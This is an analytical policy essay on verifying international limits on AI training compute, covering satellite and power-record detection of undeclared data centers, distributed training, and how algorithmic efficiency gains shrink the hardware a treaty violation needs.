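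Engineers have begun to build complete systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects from 2026. Amodo is building a pilot that uses network taps and recomputation on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, has set up servers with H100s where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes the failures too. Amodo doesn't give error rates for either project, so there is no evidence yet that they meet any of the three conditions.

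Five years seems a reasonable estimate for developing nationwide checks that could withstand a hostile government. A narrower claim, such as that one rack is running only an approved model, could be verified much sooner. The attempts to defeat Lucid's checks should be more informative than another high accuracy score, because several of the methods above worked very well until somebody tried to fool them.

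## Finding undeclared data centers

Checks on declared data centers are of little use against a government that declares only some of them, so inspectors would also have to search for the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this task to fail first. Smaller data centers are harder to tell from ordinary buildings, and there are many more ordinary buildings of that size to rule out. The other two tasks have a crude fallback, because governments can halt production at a handful of factories or cut the power to a monitored building. The search has no such fallback, because governments can't cut the power to a building they haven't found.

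### Why cooling gives a data center away

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the heat has to leave the building. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment use about 1 kilowatt, so 10,000 of them give off around 10 megawatts of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how visible facilities of different sizes would be if nobody tried to hide them. They measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing speed.

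| H100-equivalents | Electricity | Cooling equipment outside | Who else uses that much power steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | Very large plant | Large Bitcoin mines, heavy industry |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Smelters, paper mills, big hospitals and campuses |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses |
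| 100 | about 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Mid-sized businesses, in the millions |

The biggest drop in how easily a data center can be spotted from overhead comes between 10,000 and 1,000 H100s. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and they normally serve very large buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. But 10,000 H100s fit into about 2,000 square meters, and a row of cooling towers beside such a small building is unusual enough to justify a closer look. The chillers that serve 1,000 H100s would look normal on a mid-sized hospital, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but they show the same exterior, and a country can refuse to let them into its airspace.

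Electricity records can help identify data centers because their demand hardly changes at night, while an office's falls sharply. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check. Inspectors would also have to rule out other steady users, including 137 known cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. Above 100 kilowatts, the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers, not counting other kinds of business. A foreign inspector also needs the utilities' cooperation to get their records, but can take satellite images without permission. The records are a useful addition to the images because a building that looks ordinary may still have unusual electricity use.

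### How good is the evidence for a floor of 10 megawatts?

The claim that satellites can detect data centers as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents rests mainly on one experiment. In 2025 the AI researcher Joshua Clymer built a program that judges from satellite images whether a facility is a data center. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every sampled site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level.

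Four sites is a very small sample. A program that could find half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sites had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, leaving the range between 3.2 and 10 megawatts untested. The real detection floor could therefore be closer to 3,000 H100-equivalents than to 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may do better than researchers with public data.

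Searching a whole country is also harder than classifying a sample of images. Suppose a program scans images of a million buildings and wrongly flags one in a thousand. Inspectors would then have to check 1,000 ordinary buildings, perhaps to find a single undeclared data center.

Epoch AI has more practical experience of this work because it keeps a public catalog of large AI data centers. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish these data centers from warehouses and factories: cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Epoch AI's analysts count the cooling units and the fans on each to estimate how much power the computers inside can use. Where they had another figure for comparison, such as a known number of chips, their estimates were between 77% and 118% of it.

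Two sites show how much detail the images contain. At a 16-megawatt facility, not far above Clymer's floor, analysts could count 17 cooling units on the roof of an unfinished building, according to Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner*. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA*, which covers an 82-megawatt site, cites colored streaks in the image as a sign that one building's cooling fans were turning, and concludes that the building is already operating.

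Some large data centers are hard to recognize from outside even though nobody is hiding them. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centers can each hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. It expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

Thermal images could help show whether a known site is running. The British company SatVu has released one of a large Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The town's best-known mine uses 700 megawatts, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, an article on Space.com. SatVu claims a resolution of 3.5 meters, day and night, and up to 20 passes a day from satellites it has yet to launch, according to DataCentreNews UK. A mine 70 times as large as the smallest sites in question is easy to detect, so the image shows little about how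 well heat sensors would work on sites near the smallest size.

The floor is also measured in power, and newer chips do more computing per watt. Lake Mariner has about 20,000 H100-equivalents, or 1,250 per megawatt, compared with the 1,000 that Koopmanschap and Barten assume. At Lake Mariner's rate, a site just under 10 megawatts could have nearly 12,500, and that number will keep rising as chips improve.

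### What the chip counts show

Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch AI has identified facilities with 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but the two figures come from different dates. The 15% comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, published in November 2025, when 13 American sites had about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. The total reached 20.2 million at the end of March 2026, and by then Epoch AI's catalog covered 26% of it, according to its later analysis, *Largest AI Data Center*. The 20.2 million also seems to be in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips.

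Coverage has grown quickly since. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, an overview of the group's research, gives 44% across 86 sites in September 2026, and the *Methodology* page gives 46% on December 3. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*, the catalog itself, listed 99 sites at the end of November, with computers that can draw 15.7 gigawatts. At 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, that would be about 15.7 million, which allows a rough comparison:

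| Date | Share in the catalog | In the catalog | Not in the catalog |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | about 15% | 2.5 million | 12.5 million |
| March 2026 | 26% | 5.2 million | 15 million |
| December 2026 | 46% | about 16 million | about 18 million |

The catalog's share tripled in a year, but the amount outside it probably grew too, because companies were installing chips so fast. The last figure is very uncertain, since Epoch AI's 90% range for the catalog's coverage is 30% to 79%, which would leave 4 million to 37 million H100-equivalents outside it.

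Very few of the data centers that Epoch AI hasn't covered are likely to be hidden. Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites, covers the United States best, and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. It warns that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power. Its coverage has grown rapidly, which suggests that the gaps mostly reflect how much time analysts have spent looking. Analysts can also study sites in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of about 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest data center.

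A second count starts from sales instead of buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the specific company that owned them, and attributed another 1.12 million to Chinese buyers as a group and 3.36 million to "other" owners. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, ordinary businesses and scientific laboratories among these other owners. CoreWeave, the biggest of the smaller cloud companies, has 850 megawatts of data centers, so it alone could account for about a quarter of the "other" category.

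Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the remainder too, which would leave about a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, since a cluster can't contain more chips than are missing. The number of chips in secret data centers could be far lower, even zero, because the missing million could be spread over thousands of university basements and company server rooms.

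The upper bound is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates sales from company accounts, analysts and news reports, and most of its ranges span a factor of about two. A 5% error in the world total would be another million H100-equivalents, as many as the unexplained remainder. The sales count leaves out smaller chip makers, and the main ownership figures leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also records who owns chips rather than where they are, so a well-known owner could still keep some in an undeclared building.

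Governments could improve on these counts quickly, because they can demand records of what Epoch AI has to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Full records from these companies would settle most of the count, but they wouldn't cover the compute owned by others, which matters most to an inspector.

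### If a government hides a site on purpose

The estimates so far assume that nobody is trying to avoid detection. Koopmanschap and Barten find that nobody can rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They also say that their range is very uncertain and that researchers have barely studied the question. A government worried about a hidden site of 100,000 chips therefore has no public research to reassure it, but these findings are not evidence that somebody could hide one for years.

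How much that matters depends on what the hidden chips could do before anyone found them. At 40% of full speed, the times are roughly as follows:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 290 days |

Finding undeclared data centers looks manageable under Aguirre's proposed ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, because a violator would have to hide one of the larger data centers in the world for most of a year. Under the 10²⁴ FLOP ban proposed by Scher and colleagues, a site with 10,000 chips would have to stay hidden for only three days once it was running, so inspectors would have to find it before it started. They might not find a site with 1,000 chips at all.

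According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, six would use satellites to detect hidden facilities, while the other two, by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, include no detection method. Aguirre's threshold is among the easiest to support with satellites, so adding them to that draft would be an easy improvement.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

An undeclared data center needs people to order the chips, wire the building and keep the machines running, and any of them might reveal it. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend rewarding and protecting whistleblowers to complement physical searches, especially when a data center is deliberately hidden. Inspectors can also use building permits, sales records and company documents.

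Such sources are less likely to reveal small sites, which employ fewer people and buy less. Suppose each person who knows about a site has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is 98% if 200 people know, 33% if 20 know, and 10% if five know. The real chances could be much lower in a country that picks loyal staff and punishes the families of those who report, or higher if the reward for reporting includes safety abroad.

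A tip also makes satellite images far more useful, because analysts no longer have to search a whole country. The New York Times first alerted Epoch AI to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. After reading that some were in Madison County, the analysts searched images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings as similar to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Inspectors could do the same with a report from a truck driver or an electrician, if the agreement let them visit the site promptly.

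Intelligence agencies have other methods, but those that outsiders can assess also have limits. When chips in one building train a model together, the heavy traffic between them stays on the internal network, so intercepting the building's outside connections reveals little. Sensors can pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals, but only from close by. Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search. Agencies keep their combined capabilities secret, so it is hard to say how small a site they could find, and a potential violator doesn't know either.

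### Training spread over many sites

A violator might do without a large data center by training one model on chips in many places. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that training methods that need less communication between chips will make any threshold harder to enforce, because the same compute could come from smaller facilities or consumer graphics cards.

Developers have shown that training across distant sites works on a modest scale. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on about 1 trillion tokens using computers on three continents. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the run used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, about a sixteenth of the level that Scher and colleagues would ban. The run doesn't show where the approach stops working, and a government would have more chips and better connections than a startup's volunteers.

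The main difficulty is again communication. The 320 H100s that could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days could be divided among 20 sites with 16 each. If they trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 4 million tokens per step, the run would have about 600,000 steps, each needing 13 seconds of computing. At one byte per parameter, a full set of corrections to the weights is 70 gigabytes, which takes more than nine minutes to send over a connection of 1 gigabit per second. If the sites exchanged corrections after every step, the run would last almost 11 years.

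If the copies of the model exchanged updates only once every 100 steps, training would take about 130 days. The copies would drift apart between exchanges, so the trained model would probably be somewhat worse for the same amount of computing. The need to communicate therefore handicaps a violator, but an agreement with a low threshold could not rely on that handicap.

Large models are harder to train on consumer graphics cards, which have less memory than data-center chips. Training usually takes around 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.1 terabytes for this model, which just fits on 16 H100s. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes, so training a single copy of the model would take at least 35 of them, connected by slower links than data-center chips have. Smaller models would be easier to train this way. A registry limited to specialized AI chips wouldn't list these cards, and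 Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether the cards could be used to violate an agreement.

A distributed run would still leave traces. In the example, each site would send more than 3 terabytes a day to the others at regular intervals. Many businesses send that much, but this traffic would stay inside the building if the chips were all in one place, so spreading them out gives intelligence agencies something to intercept. Twenty sites also need more people and more leases than one. Someone would still have to acquire 320 H100s, which might show up in a registry however far apart the chips are.

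Spreading chips across many sites is much less help to someone who wants to break a high compute limit. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days would take 320,000 H100s. At 10,000 per site, they would fill 32 sites, each large enough for satellites to have a good chance of finding it. Keeping each site to 1,000 would require 320 sites, all exchanging data and staffed by people who could reveal the project.

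### A limit of 16 H100s

Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. A cluster of that size uses about 16 kilowatts, little more than a few electric ovens. On present evidence, the smallest site that satellites can reliably find uses about 600 times as much power. Neither power records nor aerial photographs would reveal so few chips, and perhaps only two or three people would need to know about them.

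Only tracking chips from the factory could support a limit this low. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a registry follows each chip individually, so it works for clusters of any size. That is true for new chips, but the inventory of chips already sold would have to be extraordinarily accurate. Scher and colleagues' ban could be broken in 90 days with 320 H100s, about one in 63,000 of the world's stock in March 2026. If a million H100-equivalents really were missing, they would be enough for more than 3,000 such violations at once, but only about three violations of Aguirre's ban.

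The stock of undeclared chips would shrink over time if the registry kept new chips from joining it. AI chips generally last several years, although Epoch AI notes that people dispute the exact figure, and owners would struggle to replace undeclared ones. Undeclared chips would be most plentiful in the first years of an agreement, when inspectors had the least experience looking for them. But the surviving chips would become more useful to a violator as better algorithms reduced the compute that a forbidden model requires.

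## How efficiency gains lower the compute a violation needs

Better algorithms and training data keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires, so a training run that needs a warehouse full of chips today may need only a few rooms of them within several years. The faster this happens, the sooner an agreement with a fixed compute threshold would stop being useful.

### How long a threshold lasts

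Suppose a dangerous capability takes C FLOP to train today, and efficiency improves g-fold a year. After t years, the same capability takes C ÷ gᵗ FLOP. A hidden cluster that can deliver H FLOP in one run becomes sufficient when this number has fallen to H, which takes

t = ln(C ÷ H) ÷ ln(g) years,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

If C is Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, efficiency has to improve about 32-fold before 10,000 H100s are enough for a violation in 90 days, because at 40% of full speed they deliver about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. At 3x a year, that improvement takes 3.2 years. The table gives the number of years for other clusters and for faster rates that researchers have seriously proposed.

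| Hidden cluster | 3x a year | 6x a year | 16x a year | 60x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 H100s | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 H100s | 5.3 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 16 H100s | 9.0 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

The row for 10,000 H100s matters most, because satellites seem to become unreliable below about that size. Satellites could therefore support Aguirre's limit for around three years at the slowest of these rates, but less than a year at the fastest.

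Violations of the lower ban proposed by Scher and colleagues, at 10²⁴ FLOP, would become easy to hide much sooner. If efficiency improves 3x a year, then after 2.7 years one of the 16-chip clusters that their draft leaves unmonitored could train the equivalent of today's 10²⁴ FLOP model in 90 days. A single H100 could do the same after 5.3 years. Scher and colleagues therefore warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

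Because the formula uses logarithms, the rate of efficiency gains matters more than the size of the cluster. Doubling the hidden cluster brings the date forward by less than eight months at 3x a year, and by three months at 16x. Better satellites would also add limited time. If they could find clusters of 3,000 H100s instead of 10,000, an agreement would gain 13 months at 3x a year but only about five at 16x.

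A violator who can still obtain better chips gets there sooner. If the computing speed that a fixed budget buys grows h-fold a year, the formula becomes

t = ln(C ÷ H) ÷ (ln(g) + ln(h)).

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses an Epoch AI estimate that chip speed per dollar improves about 1.3x a year. Including that improvement shortens the 3.2 years for 10,000 H100s to 2.6 but barely changes the 1.3 years at 16x. A chip registry that kept new chips away from violators would remove this hardware gain but would not affect the algorithmic gain, g.

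Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. If a similar discovery came just after governments signed an agreement, the 3.2 years would shrink to 1.4. Scher and colleagues worry more about such jumps than about steady improvement, which would at least give governments time to notice that the agreement was becoming unstable.

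### Why the estimates range from 3x to 60x

The 3x figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues analyzed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a statistical model to performance, size, data and date, and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Their method assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time, which Ho now says is clearly false. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI essay, he reports a critic's argument that this assumption could make the estimate substantially too high or too low.

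The figure of 6x comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. They then did two things:

1. They compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, to see how much capability extra compute buys. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) raised the score by 0.168 points.
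2. They worked out how much the scores of leading models would have risen with compute held constant. The answer was 0.297 points a year.

A year of better software was therefore equivalent to e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6 times as much compute. The result depends heavily on how much capability extra compute adds, because the less it adds, the more compute a software improvement is worth. Using only Meta's Llama 2 models gives 4x, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20x. The full range is 1x to 50x. Tracking the models with the most efficient software, instead of those with the highest scores, raises the central estimate to 9x.

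MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with the least compute so far. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and an average that uses the author's subjective weights falls about 60-fold. The author forecasts a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

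Trend lines fitted to so few models can give implausible results. Epoch AI's essay points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to a 244-million-fold saving in a year. Developers may also tune newer models more closely to popular benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is.

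Newer publications haven't settled the question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x, citing research from 2024. Ho's essay gives a best guess of 10x, counting all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, though he says his answer might change from day to day. The last column of the table applies these estimates to the cluster of 10,000 H100s.

| Source | Central estimate | Range | Years until 10,000 H100s suffice |
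|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3x | 1.5x to 64x | 3.2 (0.8 to 8.6) |
| Ho and colleagues | 6x | 1x to 50x | 1.9 (0.9 to never) |
| Epoch AI | 10x | 2x to 50x | 1.5 (0.9 to 5.0) |
| MIRI | 20x | 2x to 200x | 1.2 (0.7 to 5.0) |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay on an online forum, argues that three well-known estimates of 3x to 4x agree by accident. If so, their agreement is little reason to trust the figure. Two of the estimates are about training, and the third is about the price of running a model, which the essay says fell mostly because of distillation.

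### Savings that grow with scale

All of these estimates assume that an improvement saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without particular innovations and measuring how much compute each version needed to perform equally well. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than 2x. Together, they reduced it by 7.9x compared with an LSTM, the design that many language models used before the transformer. Multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7x, so their savings partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for what they hadn't tested, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than 100x, compared with the statistical estimate of 22,000x for the same period.

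Much of the difference seems to come from scale. When Gundlach and colleagues set a harder target, which takes more compute to reach, the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9x to 29x. They extrapolated this trend to 2023 computing budgets and estimated a total gain of 3,360x, or about 2.1x a year. The transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

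An innovation like the transformer can look like many years of steady progress, because developers who keep enlarging their training runs get a larger compute saving from it each year without discovering anything new. A violator who wants one particular capability gets the saving for that capability only once, and needs another innovation to reduce the compute further. The usual estimates may therefore overstate how quickly the compute needed for a fixed capability falls, especially if an agreement stops training runs from growing.

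But the evidence is thin. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with fewer than 30 million parameters and extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. They also didn't experiment with data or post-training, the training that follows a model's first long training run.

Better data may well contribute more to efficiency gains than better model design. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, describes an experiment that combined public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of text from the same years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and the newest design only 3.7-fold. Using both gave 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. This is far below 3x a year, partly because the experiment was too small to show gains that appear at scale. It also left out synthetic data, the text that AI models write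 for training. However, careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room for a lot of mediocre text.

These experiments are too small to show how useful a hidden cluster would be, since 10,000 H100s running for 90 days deliver about three million times as much compute as the largest runs in the podcast's experiment. But the experiments do show that efficiency gains don't lower the compute needed at the same rate for everyone.

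### What researchers could discover with few chips

If the best ideas need large experiments, a limit on compute would also slow the discovery of ways around the limit. Barnett's study is the most direct test of this so far. He listed 36 innovations that developers used in pre-training (the first and usually longest stage of training) for two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or their predecessors. For each innovation, he found the paper that introduced it, added up the FLOP for all the models trained for that paper, including those trained only for comparison, and recorded the speed of the hardware used.

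The original transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips, which a single H100 could do in a little over a day. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's memory among chips, used hardware with the combined speed of about 50 H100s.

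Barnett then asked how many of the innovations could have been developed under various compute limits. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half, as would a cap on total FLOP at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Eight H100s is half of what the draft by Scher and colleagues, which Barnett co-wrote, would leave unmonitored. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

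These innovations actually took more compute, because papers rarely report failed experiments. Many ideas also need later tests at a larger scale before a company will risk an expensive training run on them. But researchers with few chips would use compute more sparingly, and could run the same chips for longer. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the total compute required has also risen about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will need the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, so a cap might slow research more then.

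Some innovations are worth far more than others, so half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post in Epoch AI's newsletter, Josephson (2025) reviewed the literature and tested several innovations on a model with 165 million parameters. Three that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5x. Those that work mainly at large scale, above all the transformer, can give 10x to 50x or more, and Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gains to them. He expects export controls on chips to slow the discovery of such innovations, whereas Barnett thinks rival states already have enough hardware.

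The transformer is also the best argument against relying on Josephson's conclusion. Its benefits appear mostly at scale, yet its inventors found it with eight chips that were slow by present standards. An idea can take little compute to discover even if only large developers can get the full benefit. Josephson quotes a related objection from Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how fast AI might improve. Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few companies can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s.

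It is hard to tell from small tests which ideas will work at scale. Epoch AI's essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as having seen many innovations that looked good in small tests but not in large ones. A violator with one hidden cluster would have to spend part of the cluster's time on large tests or risk the whole run on an idea untested at that size. So a cap on compute probably slows progress, but by much less than its effect on the size of training runs might suggest.

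DeepSeek-V3 shows how much a developer with limited hardware can achieve. Its final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on somewhat slower chips, compared with 30.8 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Finishing in 90 days would take about 1,300 chips for the DeepSeek run and 14,000 for the Llama run. Satellites would probably find the larger cluster but would probably miss the smaller one. DeepSeek worked under American export controls, but it could draw on everything that better-equipped companies had published.

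### Which rate would hold under an agreement

AI currently improves because developers use more compute and use it more efficiently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the compute for the largest training runs has grown about 5x a year, and it puts efficiency gains at 2x to 6x a year. Together, these are equivalent to using 10x to 30x more compute each year. A cap on training runs would remove the 5x growth in compute but leave much of the improvement in efficiency, though probably not all of it.

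MIRI's high rates apply to developers catching up with a model that somebody else has already trained. They can learn from its published methods, distill its answers, or at least know that their goal is possible. Epoch AI's essay gives DistilBERT as an example of how much compute distillation can save. This small language model kept 97% of a larger one's capability with 3% of the training compute. Efficiency estimates usually include only the smaller model's compute, so this counts as a 30-fold improvement even though somebody had to train the larger model first.

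Ho's essay notes that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reproduce the capabilities of existing models with less compute but can't produce better models. So if an agreement stopped all training runs above that threshold, catch-up rates of 16x or more could well continue for existing capabilities, but those rates are a poor guide to new ones.

For those new capabilities, 3x to 6x a year is a more reasonable starting point. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main calculation and still arrived at 6x, so distillation can't explain all of the gains. The rate could then fall under a cap, because researchers would lose large experiments and the savings that appear only in large runs. Nobody has measured efficiency gains under such conditions, so any number is partly a guess. At 2x a year, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would take five years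 to become enough for Aguirre's limit, and at 1.5x it would take 8.6 years. Slowing efficiency research would therefore add far more time than a modest improvement in satellites.

Efficiency could also improve faster if AI systems take over much of the research. Ho thinks the need for large training runs would probably prevent an extreme acceleration, but he still gives roughly a 15% chance that efficiency improves by five orders of magnitude in a year once AI automates AI research. A run that took 10²⁷ FLOP would then take 10²², which four H100s can do in 90 days. Thresholds for training compute would be of little use after that, so an agreement would have to prevent automated AI research from starting.

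### Capability that a training threshold misses

A threshold for pre-training compute misses any improvements developers make afterwards, in post-training. They might teach the pre-trained model to follow instructions, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when it solves difficult problems. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. This claim comes from outside analysts, but it suggests how much a developer can improve a model without a new pre-training run.

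Few good estimates exist of how much compute this saves. Epoch AI's essay cites work which found that individual post-training methods gave the same gains as using 5 to 30 times more training compute. It also puts the gain from the first reasoning models at about 10x on science and mathematics tests. At a rate of 3x a year, a single 10x gain would bring the dates in the first table forward by 2.1 years. Developers publish too little about their post-training for anyone to calculate a reliable yearly rate.

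An agreement can limit post-training separately, but of the drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the one by Scher and colleagues sets a number, 10²³ FLOP. Miotti and colleagues would instead require a license for changes that make a model more capable, so somebody would have to test for capability. A cluster of 16 H100s, small enough to be exempt from monitoring, could reach the 10²³ FLOP limit in six months.

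Developers can also get better answers by using more compute at run time, for example by letting a reasoning model write out more intermediate steps. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning. One H100 could do that in 35 seconds at 40% of full speed, though chips usually achieve less when they generate text. The model could answer about 70 million such questions before the total reached 10²⁴ FLOP. A threshold designed for training would not count any of this compute, however long the model reasons.

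Relying on run-time compute has a drawback for a violator, because every question uses additional compute. A government that wants a few answers about weapon design could easily supply enough, while one that wants to run millions of AI workers would need a large data center that inspectors might find. To cover the first case, an agreement would need limits on use, such as Aguirre's cap on running speed, or an early stop to development, as Scher and colleagues want. They admit that a method that made much better use of run-time compute or further training could seriously weaken their agreement, possibly with little warning.

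### What becomes harder and what becomes more expensive

To keep a given capability out of reach, governments have to lower the threshold as fast as efficiency improves. The table shows how Aguirre's limit would fall if efficiency improved 3x a year. The last column uses Shavit's scheme for inspecting randomly chosen chips, again for a stock of 20 million H100s.

| Years after signing | Threshold (FLOP) | H100s that reach it in 90 days | Chip inspections a year |
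|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | about 320,000 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 36,000 | 14,000 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 4,000 | 120,000 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 450 | 1.1 million |

Efficiency gains weaken the search for undeclared data centers most. Between the second and fourth year, the cluster that inspectors have to find becomes too small for satellites to detect reliably.

Efficiency gains weaken the tracking of new chips less, since a registry works for clusters of any size. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a violator who needs fewer chips can steal them more easily during transport. They also say that even a secret factory for simpler chips would be easier to find than the data center that used them.

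Koopmanschap and Barten also think that checks on declared data centers would still work as the threshold falls, but would need more resources. That is true of random inspections, which would need about 1,100 people after six years, up from two at the start. It is less true of checks that leave a fixed share of the computing unexplained. At the start, an operator would need about 2.2 million H100s to break Aguirre's limit in 90 days by using the 5.9% gap in the best power-based check. Four years later, it would need only 27,000. Inspectors would have to keep making these checks more precise to keep them equally effective.

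When those checks fail, inspectors can still switch off the chips, whatever the threshold. But if they have to do this often, the agreement will lose the support of data center owners.

### The cost to legitimate users

In the simplest case, a falling compute threshold takes no existing capability away from developers who obey it. If the limit and the compute needed for a given capability both fall 3x a year, the best model anyone may train stays equally capable and becomes cheaper to train. Developers do give up future improvements, which the agreement is meant to prevent.

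Efficiency improves at different rates in different fields. Suppose the threshold falls 3x a year to match efficiency gains in language models, while a group that models proteins or the climate gains only 1.5x a year. After four years, the group's largest permitted run would have about a sixteenth of the effective compute it had at the start. Smaller runs also don't benefit from efficiency gains that appear only at large scale. Scher and colleagues would make exceptions for narrow systems such as self-driving cars, which would help, but inspectors would then have to check that an exempt project was what its developers said it was.

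A lower threshold also subjects more organizations to the rules. Few can afford 320,000 H100s, and those that can already employ lawyers and compliance staff. If efficiency tripled every year, after six years the rules would reach anyone with 450 H100s, which would cost about $14 million at 2025 prices. That would include many universities, hospitals and medium-sized companies, which would have to register their chips, keep logs and let inspectors in. Better automatic checks would reduce the burden by letting operators continue permitted work with fewer visits.

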